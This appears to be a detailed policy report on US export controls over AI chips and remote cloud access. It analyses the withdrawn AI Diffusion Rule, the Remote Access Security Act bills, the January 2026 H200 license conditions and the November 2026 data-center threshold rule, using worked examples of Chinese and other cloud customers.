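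The rule also extended US jurisdiction to covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. For example, a Malaysian data center that trained a model on Nvidia chips would have needed a license to transfer the weights to another Malaysian company or send them to China.

There is a good argument for licensing model weights instead of remote access. Sending a file to another country has a date, a sender and a recipient, and export law already covers transfers of technology. The license requirement applies equally to managed training and to bare machines, because it depends on what leaves the data center. It does not affect a customer who rents thousands of chips to forecast the weather.

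A provider may not notice a transfer of model weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and looks like any other encrypted traffic. BIS addressed this only in its security standards for validated companies, which also applied to any facility storing weights sent abroad under the license exception. The operator would have had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to covered weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator would also have had to restrict that interface to a narrow function such as answering queries. A terabyte can be extracted in six months at only about half a megabit per second.

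### Customers who leave the weights where they are

A customer can train a model on rented machines in Malaysia, leave the weights there, and have its staff in China send the model questions and receive answers. Because no weights cross a border, the license requirement for weights probably would not have applied, although letting foreign staff inspect or copy the weights could have counted as an export.

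BIS partly closed this gap with conditions on the chips. A company that used the partner-country exception had to promise not to rent out those chips to train a covered model for any company based outside the group. Validated companies similarly needed BIS's permission to do such training, whether or not the weights ever moved. This came close to licensing a rental, except that the obligation came from how the provider had obtained its chips.

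The conditions did not cover inference. BIS stated that validated companies could rent out computing for inference and give access to models through an API. It said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. Training below 10²⁶ operations was also unrestricted, however many chips the customer used. The low-volume exception did not include the ban on renting for large-scale training.

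The rule's effect on the two rentals described at the start of this report would have depended heavily on the size of the order. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance have an aggregate TPP of at least 1.1 billion, which exceeds Malaysia's country allocation. Aolani would therefore have needed validated status, under which its allowance would have reached 1.9 billion TPP in early 2026. To qualify, it would generally have had to name ByteDance as a customer, and the Malaysian government would have needed an arrangement with Washington. Aolani would have needed permission to train a covered model for ByteDance, but ByteDance could have used the whole cluster for inference or smaller training runs. Aolani would have had to find out how ByteDance was using the cluster.

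The rule would have restricted INF Tech's rental in Indonesia much less. Its 2,300 Blackwell chips, if they were about as fast as B200s, would have used roughly a tenth of Indonesia's allocation. The owner would have needed a license, but with a presumption of approval, and the quota did not depend on who the tenant was. Four unrelated owners could between them have bought the same number of chips in one year without a license under the low-volume exception, and rented them all to INF Tech. BIS would have received notice of the shipments, but not the name of the customer using the chips.

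A quota can make computing scarcer in a country, which may raise the price a Chinese tenant pays, but it doesn't stop that tenant from outbidding everyone else.

### Objections and withdrawal

Morrison Foerster reports that industry and US allies protested the rule's effects. Allies had clear reason to object, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were subject to the same default quota as Malaysia. BIS justified the partner list by pointing to those governments' safeguards against diversion and to companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It also hoped the quotas would push buyers in other countries to adopt the security standards required for validated status.

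The new administration sided with the critics. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Kharon, a company that sells trade-compliance data, notes that BIS also called the rule's requirements "burdensome". The drafters had expected only about 800 additional filings. But paperwork was probably the smaller part of the burden, since a Polish cloud company with no Chinese customers could have lost an order because other Polish buyers had used up the allocation. A test based on the customer's headquarters would not have affected that company.

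BIS announced the withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS also promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

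The text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still mattered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries settled one of these doubts.

The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a license exception for companies that develop, manufacture or store the chips, and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made ones. BIS replaced country quotas with a test based on how much computing a data center supplies to restricted-country companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, less than half of what the low-volume exception had allowed each buyer every year.

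## The definition of remote access in the Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the EAR, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It does not mention remote access, so BIS has had to deal with rentals indirectly, through the chips or the model weights. Since 2024, some members of Congress have tried to give BIS direct authority. The House passed the latest version of the bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate has not voted on it.

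### The words of the definition

The House bill defines remote access as access by "a foreign person through a network connection" to any item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

In export control law, "item" includes software and technology as well as goods. US jurisdiction extends to nearly every item inside the United States, US-made items abroad and some foreign-made ones. Most of these items are not on the Commerce Control List, which covers sensitive items such as AI chips. The House bill does not require the item to be on that list, so its definition could cover an office computer or a word processor.

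Under the 2018 Act, a "foreign person" is a company organized abroad or an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, with exceptions for refugees and some others. The term covers a British university, and it also covers an Indian engineer who works in California on a temporary visa and logs in to company servers in Virginia. A Chinese company's US subsidiary generally doesn't count, because it is legally a US company, but the parent's staff would count if they logged in from Beijing.

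A "network connection" includes the internet and cloud computing services, and the definition does not distinguish between renting a bare machine and using a finished program through a browser. The definition would not cover the Chinese engineers who reportedly carried hard drives to Malaysia if they worked inside the data center, but it probably would if they logged in from a hotel.

The definition also requires that the access occur "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but doesn't make clear whether this describes the user or the provider. Customers nearly always log in on purpose, so the phrase has little effect unless it applies to the provider. If it does, the definition covers providers that should have known who their customer was and didn't check, but not those that took reasonable care. This is a lower standard than the EAR's "knowledge". The bill leaves the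 standard for criminal liability unchanged.

The risk test is the only real limit, and its effect depends on which use the Secretary has to assess. The phrase "the use of the item" could mean one customer's use of one cluster, or any use of an H100. Under the broader reading, a single determination would bring every foreign customer who rents an H100 within the definition.

### How the definition changed

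Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored both the current House bill and its predecessor, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a much narrower Senate bill of the same name (2025) with two colleagues in December 2025. None of the versions sets a threshold for computing power.

| Version | Items | Users | Connection | Risk |
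|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, passed September 2024 | On the Commerce Control List | Any foreign person | Any network | Use "may pose a serious risk" |
| House, introduced April 2025 | Any under US jurisdiction | Any foreign person | Any network, plus other access named in regulations | No test |
| Senate, introduced December 2025 | On the Commerce Control List | Certain users outside the US with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Infrastructure as a service | Secretary determines that use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
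| House, passed January 2026 | Any under US jurisdiction | Any foreign person | Any network | Secretary determines that use "could pose a serious risk" |

The 2024 bill gave examples of serious risks, including training an AI model that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, using a quantum computer for cyberattacks, and accessing hacking tools. Because these were only examples, BIS could have acted on other risks. Before the House vote, Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said the drafters had used the Biden administration's comments to "appropriately scope the bill", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024).

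H.R. 2683 (2025), which Lawler introduced the following April, removed most of those limits. It dropped the Commerce Control List, the risk test and the examples, and it let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. That clause could have covered engineers working on site, whom every other version leaves out.

The House narrowed the bill again before passing it. It removed the open-ended clause, added the words about negligence and required the Secretary's determination. But it didn't restore the reference to the Commerce Control List or the examples, so the version that passed still covers more items than the 2024 bill.

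The Senate bill is narrower on every count in the table. Its "foreign person of concern" includes the governments of the four countries, any entity located or headquartered in one of them, and any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. This resembles BIS's test for restricted-country companies but covers fewer countries. The term also includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of" one of those governments, which might extend to a Chinese citizen working in Singapore. To define the covered services, the bill borrows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of infrastructure as a service. Under that definition, customers must be able to run software they choose, which excludes finished applications and probably some managed training.

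Some House members may have thought they were voting for something closer to the Senate bill. In the January debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, described remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill before the House had no such limit. Baumgartner's examples of dangerous uses also match the Senate bill's list: surveillance that undermines human rights, AI models that enable weapons of mass destruction or automated cyberattacks, and tools for offensive cyber operations.

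### Authority without a threshold

If the Secretary makes no determination, nothing counts as remote access under the House bill and no customer needs a license. Summaries often leave this out. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from accessing controlled items remotely without a license. Lawler told the House in 2024 that the bill would prohibit chip exports, "including through the cloud." The law-firm note *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) more accurately describes the bill as authorizing BIS to regulate and license remote access.

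The breadth of the House bill has a precedent in the 2018 Act, which already gives BIS authority over shipments of nearly any item to nearly any country. BIS requires no license for most of those shipments, and the bill's sponsors want it to handle remote access the same way. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said the bill would give "all administrations" the authority and flexibility to restrict China's use of advanced AI technology through the cloud.

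Congress could instead have written a threshold into the statute, such as 10²⁶ training operations or a certain aggregate TPP. Small customers would then know they were exempt, and BIS couldn't extend the requirement to them later. BIS otherwise faces few procedural limits. The 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to take public comments before issuing a rule, and largely exempts its rules from ordinary court review. The House bill requires the Secretary to tell two congressional committees about planned remote access rules, including the risk each rule addresses and its likely effect on the economy, but not to get their approval. The Senate bill adds a stronger check, because the authority would expire after ten years.

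The main problem with setting a threshold in statute is that Congress is slow to change it. The House first passed a version of this bill in September 2024, and more than two years later no version has become law. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability halves every year, a threshold written into the 2024 bill would already be about five times too high.

But if BIS can quickly revise a threshold, it can also quickly abandon it, as it showed when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained in the January debate that President Trump had rescinded that rule without replacing it. Amo said the bill "demands that the administration act", but neither the House nor the Senate version sets a deadline for action. A statutory threshold that required a license for everything above it would have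 constrained an administration that wanted looser controls as well as one that wanted tighter ones.

Congress could also protect the smallest customers by setting only a minimum threshold. For example, it might forbid BIS to require licenses from customers using less than the aggregate TPP of a single eight-chip server, and let BIS choose any threshold above that. Customers could try to stay under the minimum by dividing an order among several accounts, so BIS would need authority to add related accounts together.

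### Three customers under the bills

Suppose a chip designer in Shanghai uses a US company's controlled chip-design program through a browser. The program stays on the company's servers, so under BIS's 2014 opinion the designer has not received an export. The House bill could cover this use, because software is an item and a browser session is a network connection. The 2024 bill could have covered it too. The Senate bill would not, because the designer is using a finished application instead of renting infrastructure. But the Senate bill might apply if the designer rented a virtual machine and ran the same program on it. This distinction makes little sense for software, since the designer gets the same help designing the chip either way.

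A start-up in Brazil might rent one H100 for a weekend to adapt a public language model. At 40 percent utilization, the chip performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 48 hours, so reaching 10²⁶ would take roughly 1.5 million such weekends. The start-up would still meet every part of the House definition except the Secretary's determination. If the Secretary made one determination for all H100s, BIS would have to write an exemption to keep this customer outside the controls. The Senate bill excludes the start-up because Brazil is not one of the four countries. A similar start-up in Shenzhen would meet the Senate's tests for user, item and service, so only the risk test could exclude it.

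ByteDance's planned use of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia closely resembles an example Baumgartner gave the House, in which a Chinese firm rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. The House bill plainly gives BIS power to require a license for this use. Under the Senate bill, the cluster also meets the tests for user, item and service if ByteDance runs its own software on it. But the Secretary would have to determine that use of the chips "has demonstrated" a serious risk, and ByteDance may not yet have trained anything on them.

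Whether that wording matters depends on whose use counts as evidence. If the Secretary can rely on what other developers have done with similar chips, the test is easy to meet. If the evidence has to come from ByteDance's own use, BIS could act only after the company had trained a dangerous model, and by then it might have downloaded the weights. The House's "could pose" wording avoids this problem. A threshold for computing power would separate the Shenzhen start-up from ByteDance much more clearly than either risk test, which is probably why BIS would need to add one by regulation.

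### Objections and replies

The technology industry expects the bill to raise compliance costs and fears that identity checks and monitoring will intrude on customers' privacy, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Trade groups made similar complaints about BIS's 2024 reporting proposal.

These objections apply more strongly to the House bill than to the Senate's. If BIS used the full House definition, a provider would have to work out whether each customer was a foreign person, and it could be at fault for careless checks. The Senate bill would limit that work to customers who rent infrastructure and may have ties to four countries. SIIA's earlier objection that providers can't see what their customers are doing applies to both bills if BIS judges risk by use. It applies much less if BIS writes a rule based on the customer's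 headquarters and the number of chips.

The sponsors' main reply is that the same rules should apply to renting and buying. Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues for both versions on the same ground, that foreign adversaries should not be able to use through the cloud what they are barred from acquiring physically. The argument is persuasive for ByteDance's cluster, because a seller would need a license to ship those chips to ByteDance anywhere in the world. It does not justify requiring a license for access by a customer who could lawfully receive the same chip. A definition based strictly on the sponsors' principle would require a license for access only where a shipment to that customer would need one.

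Nobody who spoke in the January House debate discussed privacy or compliance costs. The 22 members who voted against the bill did not speak, and the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. The Senate sponsors' text does respond to the industry's concerns. Within a year, the Secretary would have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then recommend ways to protect license applicants' privacy, reduce their costs and speed up reviews. The Secretary would also have to tell Congress how any planned rule might affect the competitiveness of US cloud companies. These provisions might improve the rules over time, but they do not limit what the first rule could require.

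The Congressional Budget Office seems to have expected a modest program. Its cost estimate, *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), put spending under the bill at about $8 million through 2029. That figure covers the government's costs, so it doesn't address the providers' complaint.

### Where the bill stands

After the House vote, the Senate sent H.R. 2683 to its Banking Committee, which also has the Senate bill. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking website, shows no further action. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The 2024 bill lapsed in the same committee without a Senate vote.

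The more likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three other measures on chips and China to it, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). One of them, Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, went into the Senate's version that month, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

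Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal also reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes McCormick-backed language on Chinese AI companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

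The defense bill therefore seems likely to carry a provision on remote access. Congressional leaders had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4, so it is unclear whether the provision uses the Senate bill's definition or a new one. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three named measures.

### What the bill would add to BIS's existing powers

The November 2026 rule requires licenses for many of the chips used in large overseas rentals, but it relies on BIS's existing authority over chips and their end use. With express authority over access, BIS could require a license for a new tenant's access, even when the provider is a foreign company with no American staff. It would no longer have to argue that the new tenant makes a license necessary for an old shipment. The House bill would also let BIS regulate access to controlled software through a browser, which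 a rule about chips does not cover.

The largest addition would concern chips inside the United States. Suppose a US cloud company installs 10,000 H100s in Virginia and rents them to ByteDance's staff in Beijing. Nobody has exported or reexported a chip or transferred one within a foreign country, so the November rule doesn't cover the rental. BIS's controls on support from US persons apply only if the cloud company knows of a forbidden purpose, such as weapons work. Otherwise, the company can generally serve ByteDance from Virginia without a license.

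Both the House and Senate bills would let BIS close that gap, since neither requires the chips to be abroad. The Senate bill requires only that the user be outside the United States, so it would cover the staff in Beijing but not ByteDance employees working in California.

Strict rules that apply only abroad would give Chinese companies a reason to rent inside the United States. They could download weights from Virginia as easily as from Malaysia, and BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for exporting the weights of the largest models. The argument for leaving domestic rentals alone is that US authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, and that a ban could push Chinese customers toward foreign providers, as CSET warned. If the defense bill's language applies only to overseas data centers, as Faisal's description suggests, BIS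 would still lack the power to require a license for most domestic rentals.

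## Conditions on remote users in the January 2026 chip licenses for China

BIS could already control some remote access without new authority from Congress by attaching conditions to hardware licenses. On January 13, 2026, the day after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS issued a rule that did this for certain chips going to China. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026), was published and took effect on January 15. It made licenses for these chips easier to get but required the seller to tell BIS who will rent them.

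### Which chips and which shipments

Until January 2026, BIS had presumed it would refuse any license to send controlled chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, matters especially for inference because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights as it produces an answer.

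Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits. It is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP just under the limit. The B200 exceeds both limits.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the same chips go to China from a third country, or if a company from a restricted country wants them for a site elsewhere. Tencent can apply under the new policy for H200s in Shenzhen, but a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia can't. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, links the requirement to ship from the United States to a 25 percent tariff President Trump imposed on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad.

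To get a license, the applicant must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half the aggregate TPP that US customers have received of the chip being exported. An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

### What the applicant must promise about remote users

The other main group of conditions concerns people who will use the chips over a network.

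| Condition | Remote users it covers | Service it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No remote access to the chips | Entity List companies, sanctioned parties, and military or military-intelligence end users | Any |
| Names go to BIS with the application | Users in eight listed places, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there | Infrastructure as a service |
| No transfer of weights trained on the chips | Anyone the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it | Applies if the buyer or end user provides infrastructure as a service |
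| No remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips | The same parties that may not use the chips | Applies if the buyer or end user provides infrastructure as a service |

None of these conditions has a minimum amount of computing.

The second condition requires a list of any intended "Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) remote end users" with ties to Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Country Group D:5 contains more countries, but the condition will still cover nearly every customer of a data center in China. The list must include a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai, because they are in China, and Alibaba's staff in Singapore, because their parent company is Chinese. A Singaporean company with no parent in the eight places can rent from Singapore without being listed.

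BIS defined infrastructure as a service in its 2024 reporting proposal but not in the rule, so it is unclear whether customers of managed training belong on the list. People who use a chatbot running on the chips probably don't, since they aren't renting infrastructure. A company that buys chips only for its own work has no rental customers to list.

The buyer must also have "Know Your Customer" procedures, meaning checks on who its customers are and whether they may use the chips. BIS's introduction to the rule says the buyer will apply them rigorously, while the regulation requires the applicant to get a description of them and send it to BIS. The difference may not matter much, because BIS can refuse the license if the description is poor. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) concludes that recipients effectively have to adopt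 a compliance program that satisfies the US government. The introduction also says the buyer's facility must "manage and limit" rentals, "including AI model training and inference", to keep out unauthorized users. BIS's May 2025 policy statement had restricted only training.

The condition on weights bars a buyer that rents out its chips, and the customers who rent them, from transferring weights to any end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". BIS probably means that either disclosure or authorization is enough, but the wording could be read as requiring both. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the January rule has no minimum training size and no exemption for published weights. Publishing weights transfers them to everybody, so a Chinese developer that trained a model on these rented chips would apparently need BIS's permission to release it as an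 open-weight model.

### One application with three customers

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou orders 1,000 H200s from Nvidia to rent to three customers. A developer in Beijing will rent 900 chips for six months to train a language model. A clinic in Chengdu will rent one chip for a weekend to adapt a program that reads X-rays. A game studio in Singapore, with no parent company in any of the eight places, will rent the other 99.

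Nvidia is the applicant, so it has to ask the cloud company for its customers' names, its screening procedures and a description of its physical security. The list sent to BIS must include the developer and the clinic. At 40 percent utilization, the developer will perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 80,000 times as many as the clinic, but the same rule applies to both. The studio doesn't have to be on the list, but the cloud company still has to make sure that it is not a barred party.

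BIS and other agencies then review the application. If they believe the developer works for the Chinese military, BIS can refuse the license, or approve it on the condition that the developer gets no access. The reviewers don't need to estimate the size of the training run or decide what the model might be able to do. If BIS approves, the laboratory tests its samples and Nvidia ships the chips.

Six months later the developer has finished its model and wants to send the weights to an affiliate in Singapore that was not named in the application. It needs BIS's authorization to do so. If the studio has also trained a model and wants to download the weights, the cloud company could be transferring them to an end user not disclosed in the license. The cautious course is to name every customer in the application, including those the list doesn't require.

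Meanwhile, the clinic's weekend has ended and a robotics company has taken over its chip. The list covers "intended" users, and the rule contains no procedure for adding new ones. BIS could write a duty to update the list into the license itself. Otherwise the robotics company could run inference on the chip without BIS ever learning its name, although it too might need authorization to take away any weights. (The November 2026 rule deals separately with some changes of customer after export.)

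In this example, Nvidia needs a license because it is sending chips to China, not because a customer has access to them. It would need one even if the cloud company had no remote customers.

### What hardware conditions can and can't control

BIS has a strong legal basis for these conditions because the license is for a shipment. It also learns customers' names while it can still withhold the chips, which is easier than getting a foreign company to cut off a customer later. The conditions burden only companies seeking chips that BIS would otherwise have reviewed under a presumption of denial, so a Brazilian cloud company, for example, is unaffected.

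BIS loses much of that leverage once the chips arrive. It reserves the right to check the applicant's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it can inspect a data center in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. It can refuse the buyer's next order or penalize an exporter that made false statements, but neither step would recover the chips or any model weights that customers had already copied.

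The conditions, which were BIS's most detailed on remote use, also do not cover chips already abroad. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could rent B200s in Malaysia without anyone reporting its name to BIS, and it could generally send the resulting weights anywhere. If it rented the much slower H200 from a licensed cloud in China, it faced conditions on both the disclosure of its identity and the transfer of weights.

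The remote-access conditions are meant to separate military and blacklisted users from other users. They can't keep computing power away from Chinese companies in general, and BIS did not design them to. The law firm Fenwick, in *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China*, describes the rule as intended to increase exports to rental providers in China and Macau.

Having no minimum for the barred parties makes sense for that purpose, because a military laboratory could otherwise rent a few chips under each of several names. The case for listing every ordinary customer is weaker. A public cloud can have thousands of small customers, many of whom stay for only a few hours, so a list of them would be out of date by the time BIS read it. BIS could have required the names only of customers renting more than, say, one eight-chip server, while still banning the barred parties from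 renting any amount.

BIS expected about 100 more applications and 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate can't include the time it takes to compile a cloud company's customer list. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters of the cost of gathering the information needed to apply.

### The licenses in 2026

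*Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that by early February the administration was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer-identification requirement as drafted. Nvidia replied that customer identification was "not the issue", but that it could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf and wanted "commercially practical" terms. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress a week later that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. When asked whether he trusted Chinese buyers to obey the restrictions, Lutnick deferred to the president.

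Few chips were shipped for months. In July, Under Secretary Kessler testified that H200 exports to China were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026).

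China's own import rules, along with the US conditions, limited how many chips reached the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was issuing import licenses case by case and required most of each company's US-approved allowance to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to a Reuters report cited in *NYT* (Times of AI, 2026). The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there can qualify under the January rule, and mainland staff could use them over a network.

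BIS approved far more chips than the buyers had received. On November 19 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published license records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS cleared Tencent and its subsidiaries for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. In March, officials had considered a cap of 75,000 per company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Such a cap would have used the license to limit the amount of computing per buyer, not per remote user.

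Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Being listed does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so the January rule doesn't automatically bar these companies from buying the chips or using them remotely. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

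The New York Times visited two of the approved companies. According to the Times of AI summary, one of them, New Matrix, had BIS's permission to assemble H200s into servers, but its listed Beijing address was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records connected two of its main owners to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road, though no government has made that finding. The other company's office, Maginfra's, appeared unused. BIS said it carefully reviews every application for security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers during the year.

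These reports concern companies that buy or handle the chips, and BIS had their names and addresses. Remote users are harder to check because BIS depends on the buyer to identify them and the exporter to pass on their names. Reviewers may also have had little time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

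Public reporting has not established whether BIS has rejected a named remote user or caught a buyer giving access to a barred one. Congress could find out by requesting license information. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, explains that the 2018 Act requires the Commerce Department to provide this information when the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks for it. The lists of remote users are part of the license applications.

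## Who and how much the November 2026 rule counts

For most of 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the January conditions by renting faster chips in another country. BIS made that harder on November 19 by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license for controlled chips going to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing to restricted-country companies. The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined speed of about 758 H100s.

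### What triggers the license

Four conditions must hold before anyone needs a license. Someone must be exporting or reexporting controlled chips, or transferring them within a foreign country. That person must know the chips are for a data center. The data center must directly or indirectly provide access to computing to or for a restricted-country company. And the computing must exceed the threshold.

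BIS still doesn't license the rental itself, so nobody needs a license for a ByteDance engineer in Beijing to start a job on a cluster in Malaysia. Instead, the seller must get a license for the chips before shipping them if it knows who will use them. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position on computing as a service without entirely overturning it.

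Whether a sale needs a license under this section depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. If Nvidia ships 2,000 H100s to a Japanese cloud company whose only customers are Japanese banks, Nvidia doesn't need a license, even if a Chinese company rents the whole cluster a year later. The cloud company may need one at that point. But sellers can't protect themselves by not asking about their customers, because BIS expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on them. In the Malaysian case, Nvidia had publicly defended the ByteDance deal, so it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about it.

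The section covers chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product from US controls if controlled US content makes up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that sellers can't rely on that exemption here, so a covered US chip still counts after someone builds it into a foreign server.

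The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. For example, a data center in Frankfurt that rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba is over the threshold. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but the embargo list determines which countries' customers count, not which sites are covered.

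Chips inside the United States stay outside section 744.24 unless someone later sends them abroad. Delivering chips to a US site is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, even if they come from a factory in Taiwan. BIS's own summary also refers to "overseas data centers". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, nevertheless takes the rule to cover any data center anywhere, and BIS does use the phrase "wherever located".

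BIS imposed a separate license requirement on all shipments of controlled chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a higher risk of diversion to other countries. This requirement has no computing threshold and applies even if the data center has no Chinese customers. It exempts chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if BIS gets monthly reports. The exemption seems to remove only the country requirement, so a US cloud company that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance would still need a license under section 744.24.

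BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments, but the controls on remote access are still looser. A seller needs a license to ship ByteDance a single H100 for its own site in Malaysia, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. ByteDance can rent several hundred H100s from another operator in Malaysia without bringing the site over the threshold. Above the threshold, a license is required, but BIS will review applications under the new section case by case.

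### Whose use counts

BIS took the customer test from its hardware controls, so a customer counts if it is a company from a restricted country. Where the chips' users are located makes no difference, so the rule counts ByteDance's engineers in Singapore but not a German carmaker's staff visiting Shanghai. The January 2026 license conditions, by contrast, require the buyer of the chips to list anyone renting from inside China, whoever employs them.

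China is the main target, but D:5 is a long list that in January 2025 also included Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A Lebanese bank's computing therefore counts toward the threshold just as Tencent's does.

A weakness of the test is that a company can move its headquarters. If a Shanghai start-up moves its head office to Singapore and has no parent company in China, its computing may stop counting even though its founders, investors and engineers are the same. BIS seems to have anticipated this. It wants sellers and data centers to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, which is broader than the test for the license itself. A Chinese fund's 30 percent stake in the Singapore company would not make that company's ultimate parent Chinese, but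 a seller that found the stake would have reason to ask who runs the company.

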